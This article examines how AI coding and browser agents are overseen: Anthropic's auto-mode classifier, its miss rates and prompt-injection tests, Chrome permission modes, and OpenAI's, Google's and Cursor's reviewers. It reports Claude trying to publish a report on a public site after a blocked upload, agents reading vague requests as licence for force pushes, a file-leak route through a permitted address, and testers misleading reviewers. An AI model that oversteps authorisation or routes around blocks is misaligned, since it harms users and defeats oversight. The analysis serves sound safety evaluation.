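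Sandboxes are less useful when the user wants the agent to change something outside them. To send an email, an agent needs a connection to an email service, and that connection also lets it send the wrong email. Permitted connections can also allow more than their designers intended. Anthropic learned from an outside report that files could leave Cowork, its agent for general office work, through a web address that the sandbox had to permit for the product to function. The company now thinks of permitting an address as granting access to everything an agent can do there.

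Making changes reversible also reduces the harm a mistake can do. Cowork can open a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion, so the agent never has to ask about deleting a file there, though it could presumably still overwrite one. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. A user who knew that a deleted file would stay in the trash for 30 days could focus on prompts to delete files permanently.

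### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic calls the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode a classifier, because it sorts them into allowed and blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Claude Code immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and those covered by the user's own narrow rules. It suspends rules broad enough to let any code run.
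2. It also allows edits inside the project folder, since the user can review them through version control.
3. For everything else, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the quick check objects, the classifier reconsiders the action more carefully and makes a final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations, so the explanations can't influence its decision. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because prompt injections usually appear there. A separate check scans the results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

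Under this design, if a user says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel a job with a particular name, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found that name in a search or made it up. Anthropic wants the classifier to block the action, since the job could belong to somebody else.

Claude receives the reason for each block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for confirmation. *Let the Agent Do It?* questions what a denial means if an agent can reach the same result by another route. Anthropic tells Claude not to work around a block, but the classifier still has to recognise any attempt to do so.

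The alternative Claude finds may also be worse than the original action. In one case at Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for the complete process.

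| Test | Quick check alone | Complete process |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions wrongly allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks wrongly allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check reduces the number of harmless actions wrongly blocked from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40. But overeager actions, in which Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, get through more than twice as often. Anthropic accepted missing more dangerous actions in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

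The 17% represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate between roughly 9% and 30%. The cases also came from Anthropic employees, whose work may not resemble that of other users.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), the classifier might take this as permission for a force push. Adding a second model doesn't make vague requests easy to interpret.

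Auto mode did much better than the paid testers. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, and both allowed 110. But these commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to catch than an action whose danger depends on what the user meant.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because people may use different modes for different kinds of work. Anthropic relied on a model to grade the harm.

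Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks while making the changes, but the classifier also improved on a set that Apollo had withheld.

Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, which include both kinds of user. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

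According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its publisher checked against the product on November 12, auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Manual mode remains the default for Claude Code's non-interactive command, the toolkit developers use to build their own agents, and a configuration for health data.

### Prompt-injection results

Anthropic's 2026 results for prompt injection are much better than its error rates for overeager actions. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, with content scans and the action classifier running, attacks that reached the model succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against any of Anthropic's newest models. The 11.2% success rate in the 2025 pilot came from a different set of attacks, so the difference between the two figures is not a precise measure of the improvement.

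Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test coding agents. None of 720 attacks succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode. The comparison is limited because the testers developed the attacks against an older Claude model, left out both companies' own browser safeguards, and used a version of OpenAI's reviewer that OpenAI has since replaced.

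Even with permission checks turned off, attacks against the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models themselves therefore provided most of the resistance, and too few attacks succeeded for the test to show much about what auto mode added.

None of these results measures how well the classifier stops honest mistakes, such as Claude misreading a request and deleting the wrong folder. No attacker is involved in such cases, so even a perfect score on prompt injection doesn't show whether the classifier will catch them. For someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with an ordinary task, the 17% is probably the more relevant figure.

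### Claude in Chrome's three modes

Anthropic has brought the same kind of review to the browser. Anthropic gives users of Claude in Chrome three permission modes.

| Mode | When Claude asks | What reviews its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Before it starts, and for some later steps | The user |
| Automatically approve | When a check finds a risk and Claude needs the user's decision | A classifier |
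| Skip all approvals | Never, according to the mode's description | Nothing automatic |

Anthropic first says that Claude asks before each action in manual mode, but then describes a process with fewer prompts. The user approves a plan listing the websites and the general approach, and Claude can then act independently within that plan. It still asks before using an unlisted website and before sensitive actions such as downloading a file.

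In automatic mode, the classifier can see the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's safety page. Claude Code's classifier doesn't see tool results. The difference is probably unavoidable, because a classifier can't interpret a click at a pair of coordinates without seeing the screen. But text on a malicious page could then reach the model that reviews the action. The difference also means that Claude Code's error rates may not apply to browser tasks.

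Anthropic says that some actions, such as entering potentially sensitive information, need explicit permission in every mode. This conflicts with its description of "Skip all approvals", a mode in which Claude "doesn't pause to ask". A user who chose this mode and asked Claude to fill in a medical form couldn't tell from the guide whether Claude would stop before entering a diagnosis.

If the original request counts as explicit permission, there is no contradiction, but the user has little protection against a page that asks for more than they expected. Even if Claude stops for these actions, the safeguard depends on Claude's own behaviour, because Anthropic says nothing automatically checks Claude's actions in this mode. Users would be safer assuming that Claude won't ask for confirmation.

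Automatic approval, the default in the version of the side panel that runs on Cowork, also fits poorly with Anthropic's advice to watch closely or consider manual approval when money, messages or important files are involved. To follow that advice, users have to read it, remember it and know in advance that their task will involve one of these things. Someone who asks Claude to find out why a parcel is late may not expect it to message the seller.

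Switching modes may not produce the confirmation they want, either. If the approved plan includes contacting the seller, Claude might send the message without showing it to the user first. Anthropic's examples of actions that still need approval after the user accepts a plan don't include sending messages. A user who wants to check the wording can ask Claude to show them a draft.

The default suits tasks that consist mostly of harmless clicks, since a person who had to approve every click would soon stop reading the prompts. But the software could avoid that problem by asking only before it sends a message, without making the user change modes. The testers' poor results don't show that people would be equally careless when approving one or two messages a day. Anthropic also holds users responsible for anything Claude sends, whichever mode they use.

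### Similar changes at OpenAI, Google and Cursor

OpenAI introduced a similar system, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent stays in the same sandbox with the same limits, but a second agent decides on requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's own use of the system. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. Auto-review approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

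Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. OpenAI says Auto-review stops to ask a person about 200 times less often. Most of the 10,000 actions needed no approval in either mode, so the sandbox prevented far more prompts than the reviewer did.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests it received and caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The second figure is hard to compare with the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught, because Anthropic used real cases. The 99.1% is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI compared Auto-review's decisions with requests that users had approved, and Trębacz and colleagues themselves say that tired users approve commands without fully understanding them. Users may have been wrong to approve some of the requests that Auto-review rejected.

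OpenAI doesn't consider Auto-review a guarantee of security. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer.

Google's guidance for developers limits prompts through sample instructions that require the agent to proceed with any action outside the listed categories. Developers can also turn off some of the policies that trigger a confirmation. Neither measure puts another reviewer in the user's place, although Google's safety service still checks proposed actions under the policies that remain on.

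Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has adopted its own form of automatic review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason for it as Anthropic and OpenAI do, which is that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

### Who decides when the user isn't asked

The best argument for fewer prompts is that agents' actions often ran without careful human review anyway. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already bypassed permission checks, and many other users had written rules that allowed almost anything. A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions is much safer than having nobody check. It also lets an agent work overnight, and it doesn't get tired. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argued in its study of agent autonomy that requiring people to approve every action would create friction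 without necessarily making agents safer.

The argument against fewer prompts is that the developer now makes decisions the user used to make. Anthropic supplies more than 20 default rules about what to block and uses a classifier model to determine what the user's words authorised. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, the user may never learn that there was a decision to make. Anthropic also benefits when agents run longer. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though these may simply be its keenest users.

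Users can still change the rules, return to manual approval or tell the classifier which services to trust. But a person who has never seen a prompt may not know what to change.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) questions whether fatigue justifies removing people from these decisions. The paper argues that developers have designed approval around the agent's processing instead of the user's needs. Users have to judge the accuracy, safety and likely consequences of each step while pursuing their own goal. On this view, a 97% approval rate partly results from badly designed questions, and the remedy is to design better ones.

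Research on warnings gives some support for this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* says that how well warnings work depends strongly on their design. Anthropic's experiment compared its classifier with people reading ordinary command prompts. It didn't test people who saw only a few prompts, each with a plain explanation of what the command would do and whether they could undo it. That would have been a fairer test of human review, and the results might have been much closer.

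Developers could also let users write the rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies people without professional software backgrounds who set rules in plain language for spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. A rule can settle a later decision automatically or have the agent ask at the time. The study compares this with approving each action and with automated review, measuring how often each method blocks actions beyond the user's request and how much of the user's time it takes. With such rules, a user could let an agent delete drafts freely but require it to ask before sending anything, without approving every click or accepting the developer's judgment of risk.
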